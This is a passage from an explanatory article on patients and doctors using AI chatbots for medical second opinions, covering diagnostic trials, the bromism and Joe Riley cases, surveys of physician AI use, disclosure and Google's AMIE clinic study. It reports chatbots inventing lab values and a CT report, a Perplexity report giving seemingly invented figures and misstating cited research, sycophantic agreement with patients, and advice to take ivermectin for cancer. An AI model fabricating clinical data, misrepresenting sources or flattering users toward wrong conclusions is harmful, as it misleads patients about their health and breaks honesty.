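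Khullar saw how much the information supplied can change the answer. He gave CaBot a loose account of a software engineer, Matthew Williams, who had gone to an emergency clinic with abdominal pain and later turned out to have a twisted large intestine. CaBot invented lab values, examination findings and a CT report, and diagnosed a twisted stomach. When Khullar gave it the doctors' formal summary of a later visit, it did not seem to invent anything. It diagnosed an obstruction of the small intestine, which was slightly wrong but would have led to nearly the same next steps. This fits Rodman's advice to supply objective data. A patient who pastes in the findings from a medical note gives the chatbot something much closer to what doctors supplied in the trials.

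Patients also have to judge the chatbot's answer. One doctor in Everett's trial noticed that the model had wrongly reported a fever in a patient whose recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. When the doctor pointed this out, the model replied that it had made a mistake. Someone without medical training might not have questioned it. The trials also could not measure how often a list of alternatives leads to needless tests or worry, because no real patient was waiting for the answer.

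### Success stories and two harms

Published stories about chatbot second opinions tend to end well. Freethink opens with an unverified Reddit post about a woman whose doctor had said a cyst was not infected. According to the post, ChatGPT urged her to go to the emergency room, and she turned out to have sepsis. Freethink notes that people who get wrong answers probably post about them less often. In a survey Khullar cites, about a fifth of Americans said they had taken medical advice from AI that later proved incorrect. The tethered cord case is stronger evidence than the Reddit post because a neurosurgeon confirmed the diagnosis, but it doesn't show how many other parents a chatbot has led to pursue the wrong diagnosis.

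Rodman's cautionary example comes from *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*. It describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department believing that his neighbor was poisoning him. He soon began to hallucinate and spent three weeks in the hospital. He had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and had replaced it for three months with sodium bromide he bought online. His blood bromide level was more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

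The doctors established the poisoning and its source. The man told them he had consulted ChatGPT and had read there that bromide can replace chloride, but they never saw the conversation, so they could not tell which version he had used or what answer he had received. They thought the swap was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. Khullar writes that the doctors "replicated his query", which they could not have done without his log. Rodman is more careful and says there is no way to know what the man's chats were like.

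The case shows that a seemingly low-risk question can become dangerous when someone acts on the answer alone. It is not a clear warning about second opinions, because the man had no diagnosis to check. He was changing his diet, a subject to which Rodman gives a green light.

The death of Joe Riley, a 75-year-old retired neuroscientist in Seattle, is closer to what Rodman has in mind. According to The Star's *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026), Riley's oncologist recommended in August 2024 that he start treatment for chronic lymphocytic leukemia, a blood cancer that often progresses slowly. Riley put it off because he had become convinced that his cancer had turned into a rarer, more aggressive form and that the treatment would make it worse. His oncologist found no sign of such a change in his symptoms, lab results or scans.

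Riley supported his view with a report from Perplexity, an AI-powered search engine. His son Ben, who writes a newsletter about AI, sent it to two experts whose research it cited. One of them, David Bond, found that it relied on barely relevant studies and gave percentages that seemed invented. He could not recognize its summary of his own work. Both experts urged Riley to listen to his oncologist. Riley eventually started treatment as his health failed, but by then he was too frail and paused it after a few infusions. He died in December 2025.

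Ben Riley does not think AI killed his father, who had distrusted doctors for decades and might have refused treatment anyway. But in Cognitive Resonance's *The role of AI in the death of my father*, he calls AI's role "non-trivial". A copy of the essay in the AI Incident Database includes his view that AI use probably hastened his father's decline.

Joe Riley met several of Rodman's conditions. He had seen a specialist, read many of the papers the tools cited, and sent the AI research to his oncologist. But he sent it to justify a treatment decision he had already made, and he did not change his mind when his doctor disagreed.

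## How should doctors respond to patients who consult chatbots?

Rodman welcomes patients who show him what they asked a chatbot. He writes in his *Times* essay that patients mostly tell him they consulted "Dr. ChatGPT" first, but that he sometimes has to guess from a list of tests and diagnoses "that would put Dr. House to shame". In KFF Health News' *An AI Assistant Can Interpret Those Lab Results for You*, he described a patient who uploaded a screenshot of his hospital lab results to ChatGPT to prepare questions for his appointment. Rodman said that such research creates an opportunity for discussion. A chat can also show a doctor what the patient is afraid of, since people often type worries they would not raise in the exam room.

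Rodman has also used a chatbot together with a patient. He told Business Insider (*This is your doctor on ChatGPT*) that he turns to ChatGPT when he is stumped, tells patients when he does, and avoids entering private medical information. Once, the patient typed in additional details herself, which made it "a three-way conversation". A doctor who is present can ask for the kind of detail that Bean's participants left out.

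A Dutch doctor had a similar experience. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* (Super, Bawa and Asan, 2026) reports on interviews with 15 primary care doctors in the United States and the Netherlands who had used LLMs in their practices. The Dutch doctor was sure that a 60-year-old patient was ill enough to need the hospital, but he had no idea what was wrong. With her consent, he described the case to an LLM, which suggested a rare systemic disease. He looked it up in his guidebook afterwards and concluded that the model was right.

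Benton reports that Jordan Dale, a hospital physician and chief health AI officer at Houston Methodist, asks patients to walk him through what they typed into a chatbot, especially when it disagrees with their doctor. He has found that patients forgot to list all their medications or didn't mention whether a certain movement relieved their pain. A doctor who finds such a gap can explain why the two diagnoses differ, which is more persuasive than telling the patient that chatbots are unreliable. But Dale says doctors are usually reluctant to enter a patient's records into a consumer chatbot during a visit, because HIPAA does not cover those tools.

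When a doctor is slow to respond, a patient may get an explanation from a chatbot instead. KFF Health News describes Judith Miller, a 76-year-old in Milwaukee whose doctor told her that her blood tests were fine overall. She wrote back to ask about two abnormal values and had Claude explain them while she waited. Four weeks and a couple of follow-up messages later, her doctor repeated the blood work and added a test Miller had suggested. The results were normal, so the doctor's first message had been right.

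### Authority and the 15-minute visit

Rodman told Freethink that "there is a challenge to doctor authority" when a sycophantic chatbot has made a patient sure of a wrong answer. According to the article, a patient who asks a chatbot first may fixate on its diagnosis, and chatbots sound affirming while doctors are sometimes short, cold or distracted.

Stingl and Kaplan (2026), in *How generative AI in health care is changing patient expectations*, write that patients now actively compare their doctors to a chatbot. Stingl, a resident at Stanford, has more than once heard a patient say, "That's reassuring. ChatGPT said the same thing." Some patients admit that they had been hesitant to ask questions during a visit and later had a chatbot explain the diagnosis in plainer language. Doctors who invite those questions before the visit ends give patients less reason to turn to a chatbot.

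One of the Dutch doctors told Super and colleagues that he is no more afraid of LLMs than of Google, because he knows his profession well enough to tell patients which information is right. His confidence may be harder to justify with LLMs than with search engines. In Rodman's first trial, GPT-4 working alone outscored the doctors, so a doctor who disagrees with a chatbot has reason to check before dismissing it. One physician told The New York Times that he and many colleagues were being forced to ask when to "just get out of the way".

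Medical organizations have resisted that idea. In *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*, Littrell (2026) reports that the American Medical Association (AMA) and five specialty societies objected to portraying AI as smarter than physicians a day after the US health secretary praised AI second opinions. They said this portrayal diminishes doctors' expertise.

Doctors also have little time to correct a chatbot's advice. Robert Wachter told Scientific American that patients' use of chatbots to prepare questions is "generally healthy", but that he sometimes has to spend the first 10 minutes of a 15-minute appointment talking a patient out of what the chatbot told them to do. Those 10 minutes can be worth spending when the patient's health is at risk. In Michigan Public's *'ChatGPT saved my life.' How patients, and doctors, are using AI* (2026), Wachter recalled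 a case in which AI advised a patient to try ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, for testicular cancer. He said the drug itself probably would not have hurt the patient, but going without proper treatment for a treatable cancer would have.

Chatbots can also save time. Burt Rosen, who has two kinds of cancer, told Michigan Public that his oncologist no longer has to explain his scans, so his appointments have become "much more of an action-planning session". Rosen calls himself unusually comfortable with technology, and neither his account nor Wachter's shows what happens in a typical visit. But going through a long chat, as Dale does, takes time. The short summary that Rodman has patients prepare would take less, but it might not reveal the omissions that Dale looks for.

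Many doctors would rather patients did not use chatbots for some of these tasks. According to the AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, physicians generally support patients' use of AI for general health and medication questions but are wary of it where clinical judgment matters. AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results* reports that 46% would never or rarely want patients to interpret radiology results with AI without a physician, and 49% said the same of pathology results. This view is stricter than the Harvard Health guide, which says patients can ask a chatbot to explain a written report.

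Disapproval alone is unlikely to change much. Robert Shpiner of UCLA argues in Patient Care Online (2026) that warnings about inaccuracy are correct but don't explain why people turn to chatbots. He thinks people use them because they are available, whether or not they think it wise. The article cites a KFF poll in which about one in five users said they could not get an appointment or had no usual provider. Miller waited a month despite having a doctor.

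### Disclosure on both sides

Rodman writes that patients and doctors both routinely use AI without telling each other, which he calls "one of the great ironies" of medical care in 2026. His essay cites a survey in which nearly 66% of physicians reported using AI in their practice in 2024. Rodman himself uses it to search the medical literature, write notes from recorded visits and get second opinions.

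The 66% figure matches an AMA survey described in Healthcare Purchasing News' *AMA Shares Results of Survey Regarding Physician Use of AI* (2026), but it is already out of date. In the AMA's 2026 survey, 81% of physicians used AI professionally, most commonly to summarize research and write up care. According to The ASCO Post's *AMA survey finds rapid growth in physician AI adoption*, 1,692 physicians took part in January and February. Participation was voluntary, so keen users may be overrepresented.

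Doctors also ask AI about particular patients. Rodman said on WNYC that probably all of his residents use chatbots that search the medical literature, the most popular of which is OpenEvidence. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, from October 2026, reports that OpenEvidence grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About 52% of clinicians' queries concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment, and 14% concerned diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about areas outside their specialty. Rodman gives patients a red light for asking AI about treatment decisions, which are what doctors ask it about most. Doctors are better able to check the answer, but patients may still want to know where it came from.

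In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 16% of US adults said a healthcare provider had used AI in their care, and 46% were not sure. Yet 71% thought it extremely or very important that providers tell them when they use AI. 81% wanted to know if AI helped make a diagnosis, and 72% wanted to know if it took notes.

Rodman writes that, in his experience, honesty about AI "strengthens trust", but in an experiment, Moritz Reis and colleagues at the University of Würzburg found that people judged doctors who used AI to be less competent, trustworthy and empathetic. HealthDay's *Survey reveals public has negative perceptions of physicians using AI* reports that 1,276 adults rated doctors in fictitious advertisements on five-point scales. Average competence was 3.85 when the advertisement didn't mention AI, 3.71 when the doctor used it for administration, 3.66 for diagnosis and 3.58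 for treatment. The effects were relatively small, according to a summary in JAMA Network Open's *Public perception of physicians who use AI* (2025).

These participants were judging strangers, whereas Rodman's patients know him and can ask what he used the chatbot for. Reis and colleagues also did not test how patients react when they discover that their doctor used AI without telling them. For now, the better argument for disclosure is that most patients want it, since Rodman's only evidence that it builds trust is his own experience.

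Rodman warns colleagues who use these tools to verify complex answers, because models can still invent things or misrepresent a paper. He worries more about young doctors, who may never learn to think like doctors if they hand too much of the work to AI early in their careers. They might then be unable to tell when its advice makes no sense. In the AMA survey, 88% of physicians were concerned about a loss of skills. A doctor without those skills could not help a patient who arrives with a wrong answer from a chatbot.

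### Triadic care

Rodman hopes for what he calls triadic care, in which AI extends the relationship between patients and their doctor or care team. He used the term on WNYC in reply to a caller named Joe, whose primary care doctor communicates with patients through an AI app. The app prompts Joe for his blood pressure and blood sugar readings and can pass messages to the doctor. After a procedure, it reminded him to check his blood sugar, which he rarely did unless he felt bad. The reading was very high, and when he contacted his doctors, they found some problems.

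Joe's app differs from ChatGPT in that his doctor chose it and can act on what it collects. Dale also hopes for tools attached to a health system, which could direct a patient to a virtual visit with someone who can prescribe a drug or order an X-ray. Patients who use a chatbot alone have neither a doctor who can act on what they tell it nor a direct route to a visit. Gallup estimates that about 14 million US adults have skipped a visit to a provider after using AI.

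Rodman fears that AI will replace the doctor-patient relationship. He told Riddle he worries about a time when people learn of a frightening diagnosis, such as cancer, from a bot rather than a person.

US law requires health organizations to release test results immediately, so a patient can paste a biopsy report into a chatbot before the doctor has read it. Holding results back would be unpopular. KFF Health News cites a study in which 96% of the patients surveyed wanted immediate access even if their provider had not reviewed the results. Doctors could still tell patients before a test what it might show and when to expect a call about the results.

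### The AMIE clinic study

In the AMIE study, Brodeur and colleagues tested a form of triadic care at Rodman's hospital between April and November 2025. Patients chatted with Google's AMIE system before an urgent care visit to a primary care practice. AMIE ran on the company's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 models, with instructions that guided it through a medical interview. It asked about the main complaint, chose follow-up questions to distinguish between the most likely diagnoses, and summarized the patient's account so that the patient could correct it. It then offered possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the doctor.

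The supervising physician watched the chat through a shared screen and corrected any errors afterwards. The physician could stop the chat if someone was at risk of harm, it caused significant distress, AMIE's advice might be clinically harmful, or the patient asked to end it. The doctor at the visit received the transcript and a summary.

One hundred patients completed the chat, and supervisors never had to stop one. They did add to the conversation three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE when it described a past operation as upcoming.

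The analysis covers the 98 patients who went on to see a doctor. Eight weeks after the visit, Rodman and two other internists read each patient's chart to determine the final diagnosis, without seeing what AMIE had suggested.

| Place of the final diagnosis on AMIE's list | Cases out of 98 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55 | 56% |
| In the top three | 73 | 75% |
| Anywhere in the top seven | 88 | 90% |

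These figures are good for a system that could not examine anyone or read their records, but they may somewhat overstate its accuracy. The researchers counted suggestions that were very close to the final diagnosis as correct, and Rodman was one of the two doctors who judged the matches. In 52 cases no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so the final diagnosis depended on a clinician's judgment. The doctors at the visits had access to AMIE's list, which may have influenced them. Accuracy was still high in the 46 cases that a test confirmed.

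A panel of internists then compared AMIE's diagnoses and care plans with the doctors', without being told which were which. Neither patients nor doctors had seen AMIE's care plans. There was no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but the doctors' plans were more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004). The doctors could examine the patient, consult the records and read the AMIE transcript. Brodeur and colleagues think AMIE's more limited information probably led it to consider more conditions, which would make its plans less practical and more expensive.

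Doctors returned surveys for 60 of the visits. In 16 of those, they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. In the other 44, they found AMIE helpful for preparing 75% of the time and somewhat harmful once. They thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57% of those 44 visits.

The researchers also interviewed the ten doctors who had seen the most participants. They said that patients arrived with a coherent story and questions, which let the doctors spend less of the visit gathering information and more of it checking details and counseling. By contrast, they said, patients who had searched online brought scattered information that did not fit their case. Some doctors found it inefficient to read the transcript outside their usual preparation time. The supervising physicians warned that such a system might encourage health anxiety or lead doctors to fix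 on its suggestions too early.

If these impressions are right, a good AI interview could save some of the time that Wachter loses to bad advice. But the study had no control group, so it cannot show that AMIE made the visits better or shorter. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

The participants were not typical of everyone who consults a chatbot, either. They were established patients who spoke English as their primary language, used the practice's online portal and owned a computer. They were younger than the clinic's urgent care patients as a whole. The researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health.

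The AMIE study's results are not evidence that using ChatGPT alone is safe. AMIE interviewed every patient, while ChatGPT users may have to ask for an interview. AMIE's instructions also left treatment decisions to the doctor, and every participant had an appointment within days. Patients knew that a physician was watching, which the researchers think probably kept them from pressing AMIE with claims they had found online. At home, people can press a chatbot until it agrees with them, and no one corrects its mistakes afterwards. The study also could not test how AMIE would handle a patient who needed to go to the emergency department, because clinic staff had already screened out emergencies.
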